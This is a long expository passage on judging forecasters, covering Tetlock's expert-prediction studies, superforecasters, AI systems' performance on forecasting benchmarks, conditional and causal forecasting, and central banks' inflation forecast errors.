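Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, and compared them with several benchmarks. One benchmark, the "chimp", gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. It has no discrimination, but it is harder to beat than it sounds because exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, which makes its calibration perfect.

Suppose an expert gives one outcome 80% and the other two 10% each. Averaged over the three outcomes, the Brier score is 0.02 if the favourite happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The chimp always scores 0.22, so the expert has to pick the right favourite about 57% of the time to do better. In forecasts that Tetlock reported in 1999, experts who were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing, so they did know something. But an expert who gave 80%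 each time and was right 45% of the time would score 0.28, which is worse than the chimp's score because the expert was overconfident.

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the book's overall scores. Higher scores are better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each country's recent trend | 0.035 |
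| Bolder extrapolation of the same trend | 0.025 |
| "Foxes" | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| "Hedgehogs" | −0.025 |

The statistical models predicted each variable from its own past values and those of related variables. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. Such models are less useful when a country breaks with its past, as the Soviet Union did. Extrapolation, which needs no theory, also beat the average expert.

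Specialists were hardly better at forecasting in their own fields than experts from other fields. Tschoegl and Armstrong were not surprised, because Armstrong had reviewed about a dozen smaller studies in 1980 and found that knowledge beyond a low threshold didn't improve forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock put the threshold at roughly the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively. Knowledge did matter below that level. Collins points out that a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, though most accounts of the book leave them out.

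### What the chimp comparison doesn't show

The average expert did a little better than a chimp throwing darts, and some groups of experts beat the chimp by more. Many people nonetheless remember the book as proof that experts are no better than the chimp. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject this summary and say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Tetlock helped spread the joke, since his essay with Gardner calls the average expert only a bit better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. The finding about extrapolation is more damaging, because a government could actually use that method.

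The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *Tackling Tetlock* that the choice of questions also made experts look worse. Tetlock left out questions that specialists would find too easy, such as whether Iceland would have a military coup, and these cover much of what experts know and agree on. Limiting the answers to three plausible ranges also helped the chimp baseline, because it could not assign any probability to absurd outcomes such as growth of 1,000%. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but denies that the study discredits their core findings.

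Caplan is right that the study doesn't justify ignoring economists when nearly all of them agree. But rulers often need advice on the kind of questions Tetlock kept in his study, where the answer isn't obvious and advisers disagree. On those questions, a title or a doctorate was very little help in judging whose forecast to trust.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best predictor of an expert's accuracy was their style of thinking. Education, experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right didn't predict it. Tetlock called the two main styles "hedgehog" and "fox". He borrowed the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line of ancient Greek poetry about a fox that knows many things and a hedgehog that knows one big thing. A hedgehog explains most events with one favourite theory and is quick to call things certain or impossible. A fox combines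 ideas from many sources and has more doubts. Gardner and Tetlock note that hedgehogs were fonder of the word "moreover" and foxes of "however".

Hedgehogs and foxes are two ends of a scale, and the groups overlap, but foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to support a theory they already believed. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did much worse than moderate hedgehogs, but extremism made little difference among foxes.

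Foxes had trouble judging probabilities when they considered many scenarios. In one exercise, Tetlock had experts estimate the probabilities of many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or did not split up, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes, apparently because foxes found almost any outcome plausible. Collins reports that even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than those of hedgehogs. Asking advisers to consider more scenarios is a common remedy for closed-mindedness, but in this exercise it mostly confused the foxes, who were already open-minded.

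Hedgehogs can also be useful in a group. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because hedgehogs with opposite theories made opposite mistakes. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting Japan's economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that clients wanted to know the range of possibilities as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. This works only if the hedgehogs disagree, because a ruler who appoints hedgehogs from the same school of thought will get the same mistake from all of them.

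Better-known experts tended to forecast slightly worse, although the link was weak. Tetlock's explanation is that a confident hedgehog makes better television than a fox who keeps adding qualifications. If so, the link exists because producers and audiences choose experts for a style that goes with bad forecasts, not because fame makes forecasters worse.

### Five ways to explain a failure

An expert whose forecast fails should have less confidence in the theory behind it. Tetlock asked some experts in advance how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation were right, and how likely if a rival view were right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then determines how much they should change their minds.

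Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory and gives an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if its rival is. If the event happens, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 57%. According to Collins, surprised foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs only 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up at about 67% and a typical hedgehog at 76%. Many experts also showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as closer to what happened than they had been.

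Experts who did remember their mistakes often gave reasons why the mistakes shouldn't count. Tetlock calls these belief-system defences, meaning arguments for keeping a theory after a prediction based on it has failed. He described them in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998) and *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999). The second article covered forecasts in seven areas, including the survival of Soviet communism, the future of South Africa and Quebec's place in Canada. Five defences were especially important.

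The simplest defense of a failed forecast is that only the timing was wrong. An expert who expected Quebec to leave Canada within five years can say that it will still leave, just later.

Other experts claimed to have been almost right. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Communist Party would still control the Soviet Union five years later. They could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded if the plotters had been more competent.

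A third defence is bad luck. Someone who expected civil war in South Africa could say that their theory was sound, but that nobody could have foreseen two leaders as exceptional as F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela leading the opposing sides at the same time.

Experts can also argue that the conditions for the forecast were never met. If rapid market reform was supposed to revive Russia's economy and the economy shrank instead, a supporter can reply that Russia never really tried the policy.

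Finally, some experts said they had made the right mistake. Those who had overestimated the Soviet Union's strength thought this was much safer than underestimating it.

Experts seldom need these arguments in ordinary debate, because they rarely make such clear predictions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%.

### A double standard about close calls

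Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point, so anyone who had predicted Canada's break-up had good reason to feel almost right. But someone who takes near misses seriously should also do so when they support a rival theory.

Tetlock tested this in the two studies in his 1998 article. In the first, experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened a theory they held. For example, the claim that the Cuban missile crisis nearly became a nuclear war threatens the theory that deterrence kept the peace, because it suggests that deterrence may have worked partly by luck. Tetlock calls the experts' reaction "I was not almost wrong". In the second study, experts were much more willing to accept claims that their own failed forecasts had nearly come true. Both tendencies were strongest among people who liked simple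 explanations and definite answers.

Tetlock also questioned 34 forecasters in 1997. The more fragile they thought nuclear deterrence was, the more often they thought the Cold War had come very close to nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.79. This could be reasonable, since someone who knows of many narrow escapes should doubt deterrence. The 1998 results are better evidence of bias because they show that experts accepted or rejected a close call depending on which view it protected.

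Three experiments among the twelve studies in the 1999 article tested more directly for a double standard. Tetlock asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new documents in the Soviet archives, and varied what the documents showed. The experts found more fault with the research when its conclusions contradicted their view of Soviet history.

### When a defence is fair

Each of the five defences is sometimes true, so a fair scorer can't ignore them. Bad luck can excuse one failure, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five, but it is a poor excuse for a long record of failures. If an expert is right to give each of 20 independent events an 80% chance, the chance that nine or fewer happen is about one in 1,800.

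The unmet-conditions defence is fair if the expert stated the condition beforehand and other people can check whether it was met. A forecast that Russia will grow if it sells most state firms within two years should not count for or against the expert if Russia keeps them. But if the forecast was that Russia would grow after "real reform", and the expert decides what that means only after seeing the growth figures, the forecast could never have failed.

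A scorer can allow for close calls by counting an event that nearly happened as having partly happened. Suppose one expert gave Quebec's secession a 90% chance and another gave it 10%. Quebec stayed in Canada, so their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01. If the scorer decides that the referendum was close enough to count as 0.3 of a secession, the scores become (0.9 − 0.3)², or 0.36, and (0.1 − 0.3)², or 0.04. The adjustment improves the first expert's score by 0.45 and worsens the second's by 0.03.

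The right-mistake defence can also change the score if missed wars are weighted more heavily than false alarms. But an adviser who inflates a probability out of caution is making the ruler's decision for them. It would be more honest to say that an attack has a 10% chance and then argue for preparing anyway. Tetlock tried several adjustments based on these two defences to help the hedgehogs, but Collins reports that none raised their scores to the foxes' level.

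Some hedgehogs said that a few years were too short for the trends they cared about to appear. This timing defence is harder to test because it requires waiting. But Collins notes that the hedgehogs' theories differed so much that only a few of them could be right in the long run.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In a small side project to test long-range forecasting, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The project compared specialists with other well-educated forecasters, but it didn't compare foxes with hedgehogs.

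One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test. The other, asked only in 1997, was about which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Nuclear status and borders both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The table shows the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts. Lower scores are better.

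| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the actual average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Nuclear specialists clearly did better than the other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did go nuclear and 9% to those in which it didn't. The others gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so they weren't simply raising more alarms. Specialists on borders had no such advantage.

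Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had better theories to work with. To judge whether a country will build a bomb, it may be enough to ask whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. One participant in 1997 worried most about South Asia and North Korea, and expected Israel and the United States to make it difficult for other Middle Eastern countries to get a bomb. Changes to borders seem to follow no comparable rules.

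The evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. The study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The statistical test of the specialists' advantage used 126 combinations of country, starting year and time span, but Pakistan at 10 years and Pakistan at 25 years are hardly separate evidence. The study gives good reason to doubt that long-range political forecasting is impossible, but we can't infer much from it about how well specialists would do on other questions.

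Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether rescoring disputed outcomes and close calls would change the result. Counting India as a declared nuclear power before its 1998 tests made no difference to the five-year scores. Scoring forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb slightly increased the specialists' advantage, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Scoring them as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded didn't give border specialists an advantage.

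In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). Forecasters with a good record from a peaceful period may have understood that the risk was small, or they may have ignored it and been lucky.

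For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic rule instead, which very heavily penalizes calling something nearly impossible when it then happens. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance instead of 10% gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 instead of 0.81, but a logarithmic penalty of 4.6 instead of 2.3. This partly answers the right-mistake defence without letting experts exaggerate freely, since the logarithmic rule still penalizes false alarms.

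### The critics and a rival method

In a 2010 symposium in *Critical Review* marking the book's fifth anniversary, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita accepted Tetlock's results but thought he had tested the wrong people. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) argues that Tetlock chose experts for the facts they knew rather than for their theories or methods. During the Cold War, liberals and conservatives knew the same facts about nuclear arsenals, but liberals predicted that arms control would prevent war and conservatives predicted that strong deterrence would. Someone who studies bargaining might therefore predict China's next move better than a career China specialist.

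Bueno de Mesquita's method uses country experts only as a source of data. The experts estimate what each important person or group wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. A model based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, then simulates how these people and groups bargain. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, found that an early version of the model and the experts who supplied its data both got the direction right about 90% of the time. But the model's forecasts were exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts' forecasts.

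Tetlock had already questioned this record in a 2009 review. A 90% success rate means little without something to compare it with, since a weather forecaster in Phoenix can do well by never predicting rain. Beating individual experts is also easy, since averaging their forecasts might be enough. Bueno de Mesquita answered the first point with a list of the questions, which included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the Soviet coup would fail. The answers were hardly obvious, but the list still didn't provide a benchmark for his success rate.

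The second answer was to test a newer version of the model against the simplest rule, that nothing will change. Bueno de Mesquita gave the model only data from 1980 and used it to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year from 1981 to 2008. The model was less accurate than the no-change rule in the 1980s but more accurate after 1990. Bueno de Mesquita says it did poorly at first because it predicted changes too early. This is the off-on-timing defence, although here the later years give it some support. A bigger weakness is that he designed this version after the Cold War had ended, so he already knew what had happened since 1980 when he chose how to use the data.

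Comparisons with other formal models had mixed results. On European Union decisions, Bueno de Mesquita's model did better than its rivals in 1994 and worse than some of them in 2006, but a later version of his model beat those rivals. By then another group had a model that might have been better still. Competition seems to have improved the models, but a government can't tell from it which one will be best next year.

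The argument continued in 2011 in an online exchange hosted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, and Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or the symposium. The economist Robin Hanson objected instead to Bueno de Mesquita's claims. In Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011), Hanson argues that Tetlock's study had let a wide range of foxes compete, but that a contest between about six quantitative models had not, because the models were probably all hedgehogs. Bueno de Mesquita replied in Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) that the software was free for academic researchers, who could run the comparison themselves.

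Hanson wanted an open competition in which everyone answers the same questions in advance. The US intelligence community was starting one that year with five teams, including Tetlock's.

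## Forecasting tournaments and what accuracy says about governing

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Starting in September 2011, five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before January 2012. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the others in each of the first two years.

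### How the Good Judgment Project found its best forecasters

The project recruited volunteers instead of professional commentators. Anyone with a bachelor's degree who took about two hours of tests could enter, and 2,246 people started the first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran on them. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' predictions, some discussed the questions in teams, and some traded in a prediction market. Some also received 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The project assigned both at random, so the improvement can't have come from better forecasters choosing them.

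At the end of the year the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of 12 groups, roughly the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams. They called these 60 people superforecasters, a word now used for anyone a forecasting tournament identifies as one of its most accurate participants. In the second year the 60 beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had only been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average.

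The table shows second-year Brier scores by when people made their forecasts. The scale runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% scores 0.50 instead of the 0.25 it would score on the 0-to-1 version.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

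Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last week, and the average question stayed open for more than three months. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their lead lasted two years, across hundreds of questions.

Selection can't account for all of the superforecasters' lead, though. They also worked with each other, and teamwork helped ordinary forecasters too, so good teammates may have hidden some regression toward the average. But teamwork is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because superforecasters also did much better than people in ordinary teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that individual skill among 743 participants was surprisingly consistent over time. The best forecasters reasoned well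 about patterns, knew more about politics, were more open-minded and changed their forecasts more often.

### Why it takes about 100 questions

Suppose two people forecast the same events, each of which has an 80% chance of happening. One knows this and always says 80%, while the other is less well informed and always says 65%. Over ten questions, the better forecaster gets the better Brier score only 68% of the time, because the order reverses if three or more of the events don't happen. Over 100 questions, this rises to 97%.

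*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends that anyone with enough time and money start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a faster method, a one-hour exam that combines reasoning problems with a few carefully chosen forecasting questions and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters. But a third of superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile, so an agency that hired only from the top quarter would turn them away. The exam seems better suited to deciding whose forecasts to start tracking than to replacing the track record.

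### AI forecasters catch up

Since the original tournament, AI systems have become serious competitors. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest that compares AI forecasts with superforecasters'. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. It noted that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points by January 2026. In July the institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

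ForecastBench has two types of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from series of figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on particular events. Dataset questions suit AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May. Market questions more often require judgment about something new, so the result in July was more surprising: a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too.

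"Parity" here means the institute couldn't detect a difference. For Cassi's system the P value was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41% of the time. The P values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. High P values don't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. The institute concluded only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

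The human half of the comparison is weak. Superforecasters last took part in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of why they do well. The company sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the project's experiments support its claim about teamwork.

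A second objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Entrants can see the market price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), measures how much entrants' forecasts improve on the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. This comparison slightly disadvantages the entrants, because the due-date price reflected ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. But the institute's own test models also did worse than the price in the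 prompt. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

Copying market prices is a smaller problem for the parity claim, since the superforecasters saw those prices too. Cassi's system and the superforecasters also came closest to beating the market. The larger problem is that the human score on market questions comes from only 57 resolved questions, fewer than the 100 or so needed to identify a good forecaster.

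In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same new questions, which avoids the old baseline. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question on the site's own scale. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (P = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead, but most of it had disappeared by that spring. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December.

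### What follows a policy and what it causes

Good forecasts have also become cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for an AI forecast of whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The AI took five minutes and estimated a 7% chance, within the 5–10% range that a human superforecaster gave.

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a government needs conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what would happen if it adopted a given policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was behind top superforecasters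 on conditional questions.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a government, because governments often adopt policies when things are already going badly. Suppose 100 countries are each deciding whether to adopt an emergency spending programme that always lowers the chance of a recession by 10 percentage points. Half the countries have a bad economic outlook, and most of that half adopt the programme.

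| Outlook | Countries that adopt | Chance of recession | Countries that don't | Chance of recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40 | 60% | 10 | 70% |
| Good | 10 | 10% | 40 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 50% | 50 | 30% |

A forecaster who doesn't know each country's outlook should say that a country has a 50% chance of recession if it adopts the programme and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a finance minister who used them to judge the programme's effect would think it raised the risk by 20 percentage points, and would cancel it. If every country did the same, there would be about 45 recessions instead of 40.

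Scoring wouldn't expose the mistake. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.23, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Someone who knew exactly what the programme does, and answered with the average country's chance of recession (35% with the programme and 45% without), would score 0.253, slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. The tournament would therefore rank the first forecaster higher, even though that forecaster's numbers would mislead the minister.

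The solution here is to forecast separately for each outlook. A forecaster who does this scores 0.19, the best of the three, and can also see that the programme lowers the risk by 10 points in both groups. Alexander describes a plan to have AI systems do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which a machine could handle but which are too many to ask people about. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on knowing why governments adopt the policy. If finance ministries act on private warnings from their banks, adding ten public variables may not remove the confounding.

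### What a forecaster doesn't have to do

Governing requires choosing goals, and people can agree on every fact and still weigh goals differently, as the comparison of Lee and Nehru showed. It also requires thinking of options. Tournament organisers write the questions, so a participant can win without ever having proposed anything. Good Judgment says that no benchmark measures the skill of deciding what to ask. In its trials, AI models relied on data that did not exist and missed the political context that would make a question useful. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written by a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that a single probability gives decision-makers little to act on unless they also know why the event is likely and what would make it less so. The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*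 (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments are poorly suited to producing actionable forecasts of them, because feedback comes so slowly.

Rulers also have to choose when to act. The superforecasters' average score improved from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last, partly because the answer was becoming clearer. A forecaster gets credit for updating in the last week, but by then it may be too late to evacuate an embassy or rescue a bank.

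The biggest difference between forecasters and rulers is that rulers are supposed to change the outcome. A transport minister who gives a new railway a 5% chance of opening on time, then neglects it so that it opens late, gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. A colleague who says 60% and works hard enough to give the railway a 50% chance of opening on time will usually have a much worse score, but may be a much better minister.

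### Rerunning history in simulations

In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the first forecasting tournaments were still at least two-thirds short of a method that could guide policy with precision. IARPA then started a programme to address part of what was missing. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* illustrates the problem with reviews of intelligence failures, in which reviewers might conclude that analysts would have avoided the failure if they had double-checked their assumptions. Agencies turn such counterfactual claims into rules for the future, but hardly anyone had measured how often those claims were correct.

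History can't be rerun to check claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently, so IARPA held a tournament in which hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, which can be rerun. One round used the computer game Civilization V. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, members of the original Good Judgment team also entered.

Suppose a player in a saved game attacked a neighbour and won the war. Forecasters have to estimate how likely the player would have been to lose a city if they had waited a year instead. The organisers can load the saved game, change only that decision and play on 100 times. If the player loses a city in 40 of those games, the right answer was about 40%. The organisers can also replay the original attack 100 times and compare the two sets of games to see how much the attack mattered, with no confounding.

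IARPA says FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no figures. Researchers have since adapted the idea to AI. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. They give a forecaster a report on the state of a game, ask about its future, and then run the game to check the answers. They can also create two versions of a world that differ in one action and ask what effect that action has.

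These tests measure causal judgment much more directly than ordinary tournaments do, but the rules of a game stay the same and real politics is much messier. Alexander answers that researchers can still learn how much worse forecasters are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, since there is no obvious reason for that gap to differ in a game. This seems reasonable for comparing two AI systems, but less so for deciding whether to trust either on a pension reform.

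### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can use experiments to test causal forecasts in the real world. They compare people who received some treatment with similar people who didn't, then score forecasters on how well they predicted the difference beforehand.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Academic rank and citations didn't predict who would be accurate. As a group, the experts were better than laypeople at predicting how much effort each incentive would produce, but no better at ranking the incentives from worst to best. A government choosing between policies would care a great deal about the ranking.

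People's predictions were less accurate when the experiment was closer to real policy. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 programmes for getting about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Nearly half of the programmes worked, raising weekly visits by 9% to 27%, but outside judges couldn't predict which would work best.

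Language models have done well at predicting the results of survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They were just as accurate for unpublished experiments, which the model couldn't have seen in training. This is impressive for a model now several generations old. But most of these experiments measured what people answered right after reading something, and predicting whether a programme will change what they do for months is much harder.

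### Accuracy as a minimum requirement

Accuracy still matters in governing, because anyone who chooses a policy is implicitly predicting its results. Good scores on ordinary questions don't prove that an adviser understands what policies cause, but consistently bad scores are a warning sign. An adviser who can't tell which countries are heading for a recession probably doesn't know how to prevent one. In the spending programme example, the forecaster who took account of each country's outlook had both the best score and the right answer about the programme.

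Even a lenient minimum requirement can be useful. Suppose a government refuses to rely on advisers who do worse over 100 yes-or-no questions than someone who always answers 50%. An adviser who says 80% each time and is right 80% of the time would fail less than once in 5,000 attempts. An adviser who is always 95% sure but right only 70% of the time would fail about 70% of the time. The test would remove many overconfident advisers and almost no competent ones, without having to identify the best.

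A good forecasting score would be harder to fake than most signs of merit. Kogelmann's would-be voters can volunteer without caring about anyone, but an adviser can't score well on 100 difficult questions just by wanting power. The main loophole is copying, so the questions should have no public market price. Tetlock and colleagues would go further and have rival sides in a policy debate compete in tournaments, because these force them to make clear claims, while ordinary politics gives them many ways to hide a failed forecast.

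Subject experts would not do badly on such a test. A 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of its near-term questions had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate.

The questions should be close to the adviser's job, though, because even excellent forecasters have weak areas. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. One such surprise proves little, but repeated surprises in the same direction are a reason not to rely on these forecasters' general record when the subject is AI.

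A minimum standard of accuracy also makes more sense for advisers than for rulers. A president who forecasts poorly can govern well by listening to good forecasters, and can now get a second opinion from an AI system for a few dollars. Even a superforecaster could pursue terrible goals as president, and forecasting skill would help them predict how to achieve those goals.

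## Central banks: forecasts and inflation outcomes

Central bankers forecast the economy, as participants in forecasting tournaments do, but they are also supposed to influence it. They set short-term interest rates to keep inflation low and steady, and in principle they are the easiest policymakers to score. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) all aim for 2% annual inflation. They publish forecasts every quarter and decide on interest rates about every six weeks. Separate statistics offices measure inflation, which gives some protection against Campbell's law, the tendency of a measure to become corrupted when used to judge officials. The job is also prestigious enough that two central bankers, Mario Draghi and Mark Carney, later became prime ministers.

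However, central bankers make fewer separate decisions than they hold meetings. Jerome Powell chaired the Fed for about 65 scheduled meetings between 2018 and 2026, but Romer and Romer (2026) divide the monetary policy of those years into only six fairly distinct episodes. At most meetings, policymakers continued a course they had already chosen. Six is far below the 36 or so decisions needed to tell a good decision-maker from a mediocre one in the earlier example.

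### Accurate forecasts until 2021

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared its record with those of other central banks. The table shows the typical error of inflation forecasts made one year ahead, in percentage points. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

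| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

Every central bank in the table missed the surge in inflation, and the Bank of England ranked in the middle. Its errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters, so a British firm that relied on private economists instead would have been just as surprised.

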